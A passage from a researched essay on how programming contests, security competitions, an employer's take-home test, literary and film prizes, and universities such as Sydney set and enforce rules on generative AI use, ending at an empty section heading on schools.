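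AtCoder's AI rule for its heuristic contests quickly became unworkable. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025), AtCoder welcomed AI as a creative aid and banned only scripts that generate many answers and select the best. By July 2026, ordinary chatbots had started to write a program, run it, and improve it repeatedly without being asked. Contestants could therefore break the rule by accident, and AtCoder noted in *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) that they could not easily know what a service was doing internally.

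AtCoder now plans to split its long heuristic contests into a "Human Only" division and a "With AI" division, much like the American correspondence league's two divisions. It has banned AI in the short contests since 29 August 2026, but still allows a few named code-completion tools because these contests require so much typing. It does not want to keep shrinking the list of permitted tools indefinitely. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), it suggests that it might one day supply an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and forbid all others. Everyone would then have the same help, whatever they could afford, but AtCoder would still have to find contestants who secretly used a stronger model.

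### Controlled machines at the ICPC finals

The ICPC can keep AI out of its finals because it controls the room. Teams of three share one computer for five hours. According to Pan and colleagues, organisers search contestants before they enter, and the computers run on a local network with no internet access.

Yao notes that the rules of the ICPC's 2026 European championship do not mention AI. They forbid personal devices, outside help, and printed material other than a reference document. This also excludes chatbots, so the organisers did not need a new rule. An official who finds a phone does not have to prove what the contestant used it for.

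Few people can compete in person. Yao's data include about 130 teams a year at the world finals, or roughly 400 students, compared with more than 14,000 people in an average Codeforces round. The finals therefore cannot replace online contests, but they can provide a check on them. Pan and colleagues suggest that sites compare people's online results with their in-person results. A large gap could justify a closer look, but some people do worse under pressure or far from home.

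Even when AI competes openly, organisers have to stop it from misleading people. A judge told Pan and colleagues that a leading AI company had entered an unreleased model as a team in an earlier event, held on a closed network. The organisers worried that the model would solve a hard problem early and that the students would then waste time on that problem, as later happened in Global Round 29. For two hours, they let the model attempt only problems that a human team had already solved. It solved only one of the 13 problems.

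### Advent of Code drops its public ranking

Advent of Code publishes small programming puzzles every December. For ten years it also ranked the world's fastest solvers on a public leaderboard. Its creator, Eric Wastl, removed the leaderboard in 2025, and the Advent of Code (2026) site still does not have one.

Wastl, the site's creator, does not mention AI in explaining why the leaderboard was removed. Wastl says it had become one of the largest sources of stress for its creator and many users, and of strain on the site's computers. Some people took it so seriously that they flooded the site with traffic to disrupt it, and others wrongly concluded from their slower times that they were bad programmers. Wastl separately advises people not to use AI on the puzzles, because sending a friend to the gym will not make you stronger.

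Whatever the motive, the change leaves people much less to gain from cheating. They can still race on private leaderboards, and Wastl lets whoever runs each one decide whether to permit AI. A group of colleagues can settle that question far more easily than Wastl could for everyone who uses the site.

### Security contests try almost everything

In a "capture the flag" (CTF) contest, teams attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which they submit for points. The correct flag is usually the same for every team, so organisers have even less to examine than Codeforces does. They also cannot easily ban software, because finding and using the right tools is part of the contest.

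UMassCTF (2026), a contest run by students at the University of Massachusetts, set up two divisions with identical tasks. Teams in the regular division could use AI agents, which work through a task on their own. In the "Old Fashioned" division, teams could ask a chatbot questions or have it write scripts, but could not give it a whole task to solve. The organisers considered monitoring software and hidden instructions to trip up agents, but rejected both as invasive and counterproductive and relied on the honour system.

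To make this easier, the organisers offered no prizes in the Old Fashioned division. In terms of the deterrence formula, they gave up on catching cheats and tried to bring the gain from cheating close to zero. A team that wanted to win with agents could do so openly in another division. The drawback is that people who prefer to work by hand get no prize for doing it well. The organisers called the division an experiment that might well fail.

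LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* sets a simpler rule for the contest at EPFL, a Swiss university. It bans all use of language models, including chatbots and code completion, except for machine translation. The organisers considered allowing only free models or banning only agents, but thought free models would soon be good enough to solve the tasks. Asked how they would enforce the ban, they answered, "We won't." Players use their own computers and could run a model offline. The organisers pointed out that they had never been able to stop teams from secretly sharing flags either.

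A clear rule helps people who want to follow it. That may be enough among students who play for fun, but it is less likely to be enough in a contest with valuable prizes. UMassCTF's organisers noticed that many teams disliked using agents but felt forced to because their rivals did. If those teams suspect that others are ignoring LakeCTF's ban, they will face the same pressure, as well as the discomfort of having to cheat.

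Other organisers have built contests around AI. In CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF*, entrants build an agent that solves the tasks without human help. AI Village's *HalCTF*, held at the DEF CON hacker convention, has the same format, and its organisers try to give every team equal computing resources. The International Capture the Flag competition, or iCTF (2026), kept its traditional tasks and added "agentic challenges" about the security of AI agents and the new attacks they make possible. These contests have no ban to enforce, but they test how well people build and understand agents, which is a different skill from solving the tasks themselves.

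Organisers have also tried to design tasks that expose AI use. For the 2026 RITSEC contest, sylvie (2026) wrote a task with many easy steps that even a very good player was unlikely to finish in ten minutes. Many teams seemed to finish it that quickly. Another task required a trick from number theory that a model would find at once and a person would need time to find. The organisers did not disqualify anyone solely for solving these tasks quickly. That was wise, since a fast team might have met the trick before, and a cheat who knew about the test could wait half an hour before submitting the flag.

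### Anthropic's take-home test

Employers who give take-home programming tests have the same problem as contest organisers. They have more freedom to change the task, because nobody expects this year's test to resemble last year's. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has rewritten one such test twice because its own models kept beating the applicants. Hume, the engineer who designed the test, describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*.

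Anthropic tests applicants for jobs making AI software run faster by asking them to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip. From the start, Anthropic let them use AI, as they would in the job. The first version, introduced in early 2024, had a four-hour limit. About 1,000 people took it over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. It was especially useful for finding people with little experience, including several who came straight from university and became some of the team's best engineers.

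By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher if they had handed the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume started the second version, which had a two-hour limit, at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in less than an hour. After two hours, it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude.

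Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce, and thought that people who were still useful at work alongside AI should be able to show it in a test. Another suggestion was to require applicants to do substantially better than Claude did alone. But applicants usually spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared that they would never catch up with Claude and that their best strategy might be to let Claude do the work.

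Hume next tried a difficult problem from real work at Anthropic, but Opus 4.5 solved that too when given longer to think. Engineers had struggled with similar problems for years, so the model had probably learned from many published examples. For the third version, Hume therefore chose unusual puzzles that applicants must solve in a tiny, awkward programming language, using as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and colleagues with less experience of such puzzles than Hume could still beat the model.

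Hume regrets that the new test is much less like the job. Hume reports, without giving figures, that early scores matched the quality of applicants' previous work well. The greater risk is that the test assumes the organiser can find tasks that AI will keep failing, an assumption that proved wrong for AtCoder in Grand Contest 073. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.5, and Hume was already curious how long the third version would last.

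More time would help human applicants, at least against the models Hume tested. Anthropic published the original problem for anyone to try without a time limit, and the fastest program written by a person was still well ahead of anything Opus 4.5 had produced, even when the model worked for more than eleven hours. But few applicants can spend days on an unpaid test, and those with a job or children would have the least time for it.

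Anthropic makes an exception for this test. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells applicants to complete take-home tests without Claude and to use no AI in live interviews, unless Anthropic says otherwise. An interviewer can interrupt a candidate to ask why they wrote a particular line, but with an ordinary take-home test, Anthropic has to trust that the applicant followed the instructions.

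## Writing and film prizes that rely on the entrant's word

Anthropic could replace its take-home test when its models became too good at it, because it only wanted to find capable engineers. Literary prize organisers cannot replace the task in the same way, because authors write at home over months or years, usually before anyone nominates the result, and readers value a novel partly because a person wrote it. Several prizes have therefore banned AI writing, even though they mostly have to rely on the author's word.

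### Two Nebula rules in one day

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) has run the Nebula Awards since 1965. Its members nominate works published during the year, then vote on the finalists. On 19 December 2025, when nominations were already coming in, SFWA announced new rules on language models in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). Works written wholly by a model were ineligible. Authors who had used one in any other way could stay on the ballot but had to say so when they accepted the nomination, and SFWA would tell voters how they had used it.

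This rule required disclosure and left voters to decide how much AI help was too much. A novel with several AI-written chapters could have won if its author disclosed them. Authors and fans condemned SFWA for not taking a full stand against AI, according to Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI*. The genre reporter Jason Sanford (2025) noted that the association gave way after a few hours of complaints.

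SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, announced the new wording the same day in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (2025). Works written "either wholly or partially" by a model were now ineligible. Authors still had to disclose any use of a model while writing, but SFWA would now disqualify the work instead of informing voters. Three days later, SFWA's board apologised for the distress it had caused, said its attempt to inform voters had "made things worse", and opened a survey on how writers use these tools.

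SFWA made the reversal during nominations, when the Nebula rulebook says the board should try hard not to change the rules. The ban also applied to works published in 2025. Authors had finished nearly all of those before SFWA announced it, so the ban could remove finished works from that year's ballot but couldn't affect how they were written.

The stricter rule also had critics. Friedman (2025), in *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process*, expected people who disliked a winner to accuse the author of using AI, and quoted Sanford's warning against a "witch hunt" over minor uses. The writer Erin Underwood argued in an open letter that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility. The letter had drawn nearly 150 comments by the end of the year.

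### Small and unnoticed uses

The AI rule in SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* has no exception for minor use. Read literally, it disqualifies a novelist who asked a chatbot one question about sailing ships while writing a chapter. SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) gave more practical guidance in February.

| What the author did | How the guidance treats it |
|---|---|
| Had a model draft any of the text, or pasted in its output | Disqualifying |
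| Had a model change the tone or style of a passage | Disqualifying |
| Had a model summarise or rewrite a passage | Disqualifying |
| Used a spellchecker or rule-based editing software | Generally acceptable |
| Searched a database | Generally acceptable |
| Used accessibility tools | Generally acceptable, unless they do any of the things above |
| Asked a chatbot for ideas or background facts | Not among the examples |

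The guidance distinguishes software that follows fixed rules from software that generates text, but authors often cannot tell which kind they are using. SFWA acknowledges in its survey that language models are used in spelling, grammar and translation tools. A committee is compiling a library of common writing tools that will explain which ones contain models and how to turn the models off. Meanwhile, authors may break the rule or fail to disclose a use without knowing it.

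SFWA's Nebula rules have no exemption for trivial AI use. SFWA notes that the Authors Guild, which certifies books as human-authored, applies a "de minimis" standard, under which some uses are too small to count. The Nebula Awards Commissioner decides whether a work is eligible, and authors can appeal to a three-person rules committee and then to the board.

SFWA admits that it cannot always tell whether an author used a model, and says it supports authors' "good faith statements". Collecting those statements takes time. *Nebula Awards Finalists Announced* (March 2026) listed seven finalists as provisional because SFWA was still waiting for them to accept and to answer the question about language models. The seven were one video game and all six film and television entries. Voting opened on the evening the ballot was published.

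The delay may just mean that film studios answer letters slowly. But a novelist can vouch for the whole book, while a screenwriter may not know what other people at the studio did to the script. One position respondents could choose in SFWA's survey was that some writers work for companies that make decisions about AI without them.

### The Academy asks for more information

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, was at first much closer to permitting AI. Its 2025 announcement, *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 98TH OSCARS®*, said that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Like SFWA's first rule, it left the judgment to voters, who were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship.

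The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its rules a year later. Its *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS®* requires screenplays to be "human-authored". Rottenberg reports in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* that acting awards are now only for performances "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". AI-generated actors already existed. In March, a post on the Instagram account of one, Norwood, had said that it couldn't wait to go to the Oscars, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026).

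The Academy also reserved the right to request more information about how filmmakers used AI and about human authorship. SFWA's disclosure rule doesn't provide this power, but the Academy's answers would come from people who could lose an Oscar over them. For a screenplay, the obvious evidence would be drafts and dated files. Acting should be easier to check, because a film crew sees the actor perform, and a studio that passed off a synthetic performance as real would need many people to keep quiet.

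The "human-authored" standard also seems looser than the Nebula rule. A script is plausibly still human-authored if the screenwriter asked a chatbot for background facts and then wrote every line. The Academy can therefore ask about small uses of AI without having to disqualify everyone who admits to one.

### What counted as proof in 2026

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is free to enter and accepts only unpublished stories, received more than 7,800 entries in 2026. Soon after it named five regional winners in May, readers accused several of them of using AI. One accuser rated two of the stories 100% and 88% AI-written, according to Scroll.in. *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize* (Gibbs and Coto, 2026) reports that the publisher of Granta, the magazine that printed the winning stories, said it had asked the chatbot Claude about a third story,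 by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. A single answer from a chatbot is poor evidence when nobody knows how often it mistakes human writing for AI writing.

In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), Razmi Farook, the head of the foundation that runs the prize, said every shortlisted writer had personally stated that they used no AI. Farook said the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable test existed. The prize did not use detectors because giving them unpublished work raised concerns about consent and ownership. That is a fair reason not to scan thousands of entries without asking, but a weaker one for the winners, whose stories were public by then and had already been through other people's detectors.

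The Commonwealth Foundation spent a month interviewing the regional winners and looking at their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) announced that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the stories. Nazir said he had written six or seven drafts, using speech-to-text software on a phone. Granta still ended its partnership with the prize and decided to stop entering publishing partnerships in which it has no editorial control, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*. The foundation then postponed the opening of its next contest until January 2027 to review the rules (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*).

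In October the Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation. The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. He denied using AI. The prize interviewed him, the judges and the story's first publisher. An independent forensic investigator also examined the files. They found four successive Word documents representing up to 27 hours of work, and no evidence that AI had produced the story, according to the Caine Prize's *Press*, and the award stood.

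Drafts like these show that somebody spent a long time on a document. They are weaker evidence of who wrote the sentences, because a person could type out a model's text and then spend hours editing it. Drafts that show the author trying ideas and abandoning them are much better evidence. The Caine Prize's announcement gives the number of drafts and hours but does not describe what changed between drafts.

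NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that The Atlantic defended its article by saying Pangram had classed all 25 previous winners as entirely human. This check is sensible but small, since a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still clear all 25 about 7% of the time. Larger tests have found that Pangram's false positive rate is far lower, so its result deserved an investigation. Kundizeza had nothing specific to answer in the result itself, but he could show an investigator his files.

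All the authors accused in the year's main scandals were nonwhite, NPR notes, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called the accusations racist. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that social media users also asked whether people were unfairly targeting Black authors. Most studies of the AI detector Pangram have found no false flags on the work of non-native English speakers. But people can still use an accurate detector unfairly if they run it only on writers they already suspect. Checking every finalist, or none, would avoid that problem.

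Document records can also count against an author. In September, France's Goncourt prize dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after accusations that he had used AI, which he denied, according to Reuters' *France’s prestigious Goncourt prize drops novel after author accused of using AI* (2026). His publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him in October. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an outside review had reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working files. Boréal said it still did not know how much AI he had used, though the amount would not matter under a rule like the Nebulas'.

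The judges' opinion added little in any of these cases. At least seven people had read each winning Commonwealth story, but their later confidence in it was hardly independent of their decision to choose it.

### What a signed statement can do

An attestation is useful even if nobody can check it, because it tells authors what the organisers consider cheating. Many would otherwise have to guess. The Nebula guidance is fairly clear about rewriting, so an author who thought it was acceptable to polish a paragraph with a chatbot can learn that it isn't.

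A signed statement that the work is human-written also makes a later admission punishable. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, said that about one page of the 143-page novel involved ChatGPT, and kept the prize. In 2025 the author of the web novel that won the top fantasy award from AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher, said that AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and a planned manga and changed its rules, but Yu found no confirmation that it formally revoked the award. An author who had signed such a statement would have had a much weaker case against a penalty. The risk of a penalty also gives authors a reason not to admit that they used AI.

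Organisers also hope that attestations will reassure readers. They did not reassure readers of the Commonwealth prize, whose shortlisted writers had all given their word before the row began. The Caine Prize will nevertheless require declarations for 2027 from publishers, for every story they submit, and from all shortlisted writers. It is also adding guidance for judges and a published process for handling concerns. The process may well help more than the declarations, because writers will know in advance how the prize would investigate an accusation and can keep their drafts.

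The main objection to attestations is that they penalise honest people. The Nebula rule disqualifies an author who admits that a chatbot rewrote one paragraph, but not one who had a chatbot write half the book and denies it. Authors who used no AI can also lose to somebody who lied. Many applicants to the master's programme signed a statement and submitted AI-written essays anyway, which suggests that this is a real risk when the prize is valuable.

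SFWA's first rule was better in this respect, since authors could disclose AI use and stay on the ballot. But voters hostile to AI would probably have rejected most of those works, so authors would still have had a reason to hide it. An exemption for trivial uses would help more, because authors could safely admit to them while the ban on AI-written prose stayed in place.

### Why the prizes did not permit AI

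Allowing AI works for some prizes, because entrants can admit to using it and still win. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, for very short science fiction, accepts AI-assisted stories. According to Yu, the organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in the 2026 contest as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another extensively rewrote material from ChatGPT.

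If AI use had made no difference, the chance of three or more AI-assisted stories among the four winners would have been only about 4%. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because there were only four winners and AI use may have been more common in the general division than in the contest as a whole. If AI did help, writers who prefer to work without it will feel pressure to use it, as the security teams at UMassCTF did.

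SFWA's members had several reasons to reject that outcome. Many of these writers believe that AI companies built their models from pirated books. Ristau wrote in SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) that "our work is being stolen, plagiarized, and degraded". Correspondence players had no comparable grievance against chess engines. SFWA's members also nominate and vote for the Nebulas, so an award they no longer respected would be worth little.

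The purpose of the award matters even more. A correspondence chess game still has a winner if both players use engines, and the ICCF can record the result without deciding who thought of each move. A literary prize honours an author for writing something. Even in its first announcement, which members considered too lenient, SFWA said that the Nebulas honour writers and their work, "not the LLMs they employ". If the prize permitted AI-written prose, voters could no longer assume that the credited author wrote the passages they admired.

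AI could also lead to more entries than people can read, though these organisations did not give this as a reason. One Hoshi entrant, Kamome Ashizawa, used AI to produce 101 stories in three weeks. The Commonwealth prize has people read nearly 8,000 entries a year, and a few hundred entrants working at that rate could overwhelm them unless the prize limited how many stories each could submit.

Prizes for AI writing can exist alongside those that ban it. When organisers in France proposed a prize for machine-made novels, Dancey-Downs objected in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the prize would send the wrong message. Like the separate divisions in chess and programming, such a prize would leave other prizes with a ban to enforce, because an author could enter an AI-written novel for the Goncourt, which offers much more prestige.

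## Universities and schools: supervised tests and open coursework

Unlike a literary prize, a university can make people write under supervision. In the years before ChatGPT, universities were doing less of this. Students write essays and other coursework unsupervised, over days or weeks. Exams mostly stayed in supervised halls until 2020, when the pandemic forced universities to let students take them at home.

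Many universities kept home exams after the pandemic. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the reasons: home exams depend less on memorising, suit students with mental health conditions or responsibilities that make it hard to get to campus, and don't require the university to find exam halls for a growing number of students. Because students took these exams at home, AI could do much of the work that counts towards a degree as soon as it could write a decent essay.

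The University of Sydney published figures that show how exposed it was. The University of Sydney's *Program level assessment design and the two-lane approach* (2024) lists every type of task its courses used that year, with its share of the marks and how secure it probably was. Added up, the figures for an average course are:

| Type of task | Share of marks |
|---|---|
| Supervised exams and tests | 14.5% |
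| Insecure tasks, such as assignments, theses and online tasks | 67.5% |
| Tasks whose security was unclear | 18% |

Take-home assignments alone carried 40.8% of the marks. The university was fairly strict and counted even presentations as insecure, but by any reasonable count most marks came from unsupervised work.

### Thirty-three invented students

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe and colleagues tested whether markers at the University of Reading would notice exam answers written entirely by AI. The university's IT staff created accounts for 33 fictitious students. The researchers used these accounts to submit 63 sets of answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. The markers did not know about the experiment.

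Students had two and a half hours for the four-part short-answer exams, with up to 200 words per question, and eight hours to write 1,500 words for the essay exams. The researchers gave each question to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, with a one-sentence instruction. They removed any reference lists, formatted the answers minimally, and submitted them otherwise unchanged. When two invented students had to answer the same question, the researchers clicked a button to generate another answer.

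Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of poor practice, and mentioned AI in only two of those. They flagged none of the 17 essays. The sample is small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Even 15% would be a poor result for a university that relied on its markers to enforce a ban.

The invented students also got better marks than the real ones, by just over five percentage points on average, or about half the gap between degree classes. Only 16% of real submissions beat the typical AI submission in the same module. In the one final-year module, however, the AI essays scored towards the bottom of the range. Scarfe and colleagues wondered whether GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but they had submitted only three essays for that module and were wary of drawing strong conclusions from them.

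The study is dated because both AI models and detectors have improved. Models are now much better than GPT-4, so the final-year result is no longer reassuring. The markers in 2023 had no detection software built into their systems, and the researchers submitted unedited AI text, so a university with good software would probably catch most of the invented students today. Real students who edit the model's text, or take only its argument, would be much harder to catch.

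### What students use AI for

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that.

| What students had done for assessed work | Share |
|---|---|
| Had AI explain a concept | 61% |
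| Had AI summarise an article | 49% |
| Had AI structure their thoughts | 39% |
| Had AI generate text, then edited it | 25% |
| Put AI text directly into the work | 12% |

The last figure was 3% in the 2024 survey and 8% in 2025. It comes from students' own answers, so it is probably too low. The pollsters also did not ask whether the university had allowed each use, and some students had been told to use AI.

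These figures make it hard to defend a ban on all AI help in coursework. If a university counted getting an explanation from a chatbot as cheating, most of its students would be breaking the rules. A ban on pasting in unedited AI text would affect far fewer students, but the university would have to tell them apart from the quarter of students who edited the text first.

### Rules that leave the task unchanged

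Corbin and colleagues divide universities' responses into "discursive" and "structural" changes. A discursive change gives students new instructions about the same task. Its success depends entirely on "student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance", as they are quoted in a summary from Duke Kunshan University. A structural change alters the task so that students cannot complete it in the forbidden way, or so that it does not matter if they do.

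The argument is about validity, meaning whether a mark measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a lecturer sets an essay to find out whether students can build an argument, and AI can write a good essay. A high mark might then mean that the student can argue well, or that the student had AI do it. If the lecturer adds the words "no AI", some students will comply and others won't, so the marks will partly reflect whether students obeyed the rule. In the Reading exams, an average student gave up about five percentage points by keeping to the rules.

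Graded permission schemes are the main alternative. The best known is the AI Assessment Scale, whose original version Perkins and colleagues published in 2024. It has five levels, from no AI, through help with planning and drafting, to unrestricted use and experiments with the technology. Crawford (2026) describes it as popular, but as an example of something universities superimpose on their existing assessments.

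The scale's developers have responded to such criticism by saying that they meant the scale to help teachers design tasks and discuss them with students, not to serve as a security measure. Their revised wording for the no-AI level also requires a controlled environment. That is a good answer for the lowest level, since Corbin and colleagues want supervised tests. It doesn't help with the levels in between, because if students may use AI to plan an essay at home but not to draft it, nobody can see whether they also used it for the draft.

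Even so, clear levels help students who want to follow them. Western Carolina University's *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026) calls such schemes helpful first steps because they give people a shared language, but acknowledges that they depend on rules nobody can enforce. Carrigan worries that trust in degrees could collapse before universities finish redesigning assessment, because the work is slow and they have so little money. He wants them to use clearer rules in the meantime without letting those rules crowd out the redesign.

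I think advice about good and bad uses of AI does no harm if students lose nothing by following it, but it becomes a problem when a lecturer marks work as though everyone had followed it.

### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney bases its whole assessment system on this distinction. Danny Liu, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, proposed the system with Adam Bridgeman in 2023. The university now assigns every assessment to one of two "lanes", secure or open.

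Students do secure assessments in person and under supervision. *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, from the University of Sydney, lists final exams, tests during the semester, and supervised classwork and placements as secure assessments. The examiner decides whether to forbid, restrict or allow AI. An architecture student might have to use an image generator in front of an examiner who plays the client, because architects now use such tools at work.

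The University of Sydney treats all unsupervised assessment as open, including essays, data analysis, online quizzes and dissertations. Lecturers cannot ban or restrict AI in these tasks, but they can recommend good ways to use it. The university compares this to a menu from which students may order anything. Its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rejects traffic-light systems and scales that limit AI use in open work, arguing that restrictions the university cannot enforce make marks less valid.

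The University of Sydney criticises rules that can't be enforced, but it has kept one, which requires students to acknowledge any AI they use in open coursework. The university's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* explains that students who acknowledge their use commit no breach. The university can't reliably tell who has left out the acknowledgement, but students have much less reason to hide something they are allowed to do, so they are more likely to follow this rule than a ban.

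### Enough supervised evidence for a degree

Supervising every task would be impractical. University of Sydney students made more than 2.2 million submissions in 2024 and sat about 287,000 supervised exams and tests. Supervising all of that work would have required nearly eight times as many sittings.

The university therefore plans supervision across a whole degree. Staff list what a graduate must be able to do, then choose when students must prove each ability in person. Some courses can have only open work if students prove the same abilities under supervision elsewhere in the degree. The university says that students who use AI to avoid learning in open tasks will fail the supervised ones.

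The Graduate Certificate in Educational Studies (Higher Education), a qualification for university teachers, has four courses, and students take two each semester. In 2024, two of the four included an "interactive oral", a conversation in which students apply what they have learned to a realistic situation. The other two courses had no secure assessment, but students had to pass both orals to complete the certificate.

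This is much harder in a degree where students choose most of their courses, because two graduates may share few courses. Sydney suggests a compulsory course at the end of each major, or one exam for several courses. The exam would have a shared section on core knowledge and a choice of questions on the rest. First-year chemistry students already do the same laboratory assessments whether they take the introductory course or the standard one.

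The University of Sydney had a legal reason to hurry, because Australian law requires universities to show that graduates have achieved what their degree promises. In 2024, it admitted that many of its flexible degrees probably did not comply, since students could graduate simply by collecting enough credit.

### How the marks divide

An introductory engineering computing course at the University of Sydney in the second half of 2026 combines a supervised exam with coursework that allows AI. According to the course's *Unit outline*, the two-hour closed-book exam is worth 40% of the marks and forbids AI. Group work in class, in which students trace and debug code and criticise AI's output, is worth 20% and allows it. Smaller tasks, including an early quiz, make up the rest.

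The exam is also a "hurdle task", which students must pass to pass the course. This requirement matters more than the exam's 40% weighting. Without it, if all the other work were open to AI, a student who scored 85% on that work would have 51 marks out of 100, enough to pass the course without answering a single exam question.

The exam hurdle does less to protect the grades of people who pass. Suppose two students each score 50% in the exam, which is enough to clear the hurdle. If one gets 90% for coursework with a lot of help from AI and the other gets 60% without it, their final marks are 74% and 56%. Neither has cheated, but an employer who reads the marks as a measure of unaided ability will be misled.

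Sydney could avoid this by grading only secure work and marking open work as pass or fail, which some of its departments have considered. But the university also suggests giving open work more weight, because students put most of their effort into it and marks motivate them. It has not fully settled which of these conflicting aims should take priority.

Some of the tests that students must pass also look rather weak. In a pharmacy honours course, the University of Sydney's *Unit outline* gives 60% of the marks to a 3,250-word thesis, for which students may use AI. They must also pass a five-minute question session, worth 7.5%, a week before the thesis is due. Five minutes may be enough to expose someone who knows nothing about the project, but it is hardly enough to establish who did the analysis. The examiners also cannot ask about the final version, because it has not yet been submitted.

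### What has happened since 2025

Sydney introduced the system in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Students may use AI in most assessments unless told otherwise |
| Second semester of 2025 | Every assessment is labelled secure or open, and lecturers can no longer ban AI in open work |
| End of 2025 | Deadline for departments to write an assessment plan for every degree |
| 2026 | Departments redesign courses and assessments to fit the plans |
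| 2027 | Online degrees will probably all require some assessment in person |

The University of Sydney does not count a remote exam as a secure assessment, even with a camera on the student. Accountancy bodies have also come to distrust such exams. Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* (2025) suggests that online students could instead use exam centres, partner institutions or short residential courses.

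The university expected the full change to take two or three years, starting with final-year assessments. Its latest plan, *Education in the age of AI* (University of Sydney, August 2026), proposes "progression points", where students must prove certain abilities before they move on to harder work, and early pass/fail courses in essential skills. Before graduating, students would have to meet a minimum standard on every outcome the degree promises, so a strong result in one area could not make up for a failure in another.

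Most of the evidence so far is about what Sydney has changed, not how well the changes work. The university has revised its policies and relabelled its assessments, and its course outlines follow the new rules. But the assessment chapter of the August plan contains no figures on marks, failure rates or misconduct cases since the change. The most useful figure would be how many students do well in open work and then fail the supervised hurdle. If hardly any do, either students are learning despite AI or the hurdles are too easy.

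### The regulator's advice

Australia's regulator, TEQSA, wants every university to make changes of this kind. Its *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises them to put redesign ahead of detection, which TEQSA considers all but impossible to do with certainty. For each task, it says, universities can allow AI within stated limits, make AI irrelevant to what the task measures, or supervise the students. TEQSA adds that allowing any AI in a task usually means allowing AI to do all of it.

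Planning supervision across the whole degree, as Sydney does, is one of three approaches TEQSA describes. It needs fewer supervised tests in the long run, but it takes a lot of coordination, and lecturers may resent losing control of their courses. TEQSA also found few successful examples in flexible degrees, where Sydney has the most work to do.

A university can instead put at least one supervised task in every course. Lecturers understand this immediately and can start next semester. But the university then has to run dozens of separate tasks and depends on all of them being secure. The University of Sydney ran about 6,700 course offerings in 2024 and held around 2,360 supervised exams and tests. At least 4,300 or so offerings therefore had no supervised exam or test, though some of them had supervised laboratory work or placements.

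The remaining option is to combine the two approaches, for example by planning assessments across a whole major and securing those in optional courses one course at a time. This suits large, complicated degrees, but students may be confused when the rules change from course to course.

Other Australian universities are following similar timetables. Curtin University switched off Turnitin's AI detection in January 2026. It does not let staff use other detectors and advises them not to ban AI in unsupervised work. From 2027, each Curtin degree must have either supervised assessment in every course or an assessment plan for the whole degree. UNSW in Sydney will require secure assessment of what students are meant to learn in each degree from January 2027, and assessment planning across whole degrees a year later.

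Some of the same people are behind much of this apparently broad consensus. Liu and Phillip Dawson, two of the three writers of *Talk is cheap*, were also in the core group that wrote TEQSA's advice, which cites their paper. The regulator's support therefore does not independently confirm the paper's argument, although the advice is more than one group's opinion because dozens of specialists from other universities also contributed.

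TEQSA's advice on detection also needs qualifying, because a university that bans detectors gives up an easy way to find students who cheat by handing in a model's text unchanged. The advice is sounder for cases where students submit mixed text or take their ideas from a model. In the British survey, students were more likely to have done either of these than to have put AI text directly into their work.

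### Schools and honour codes

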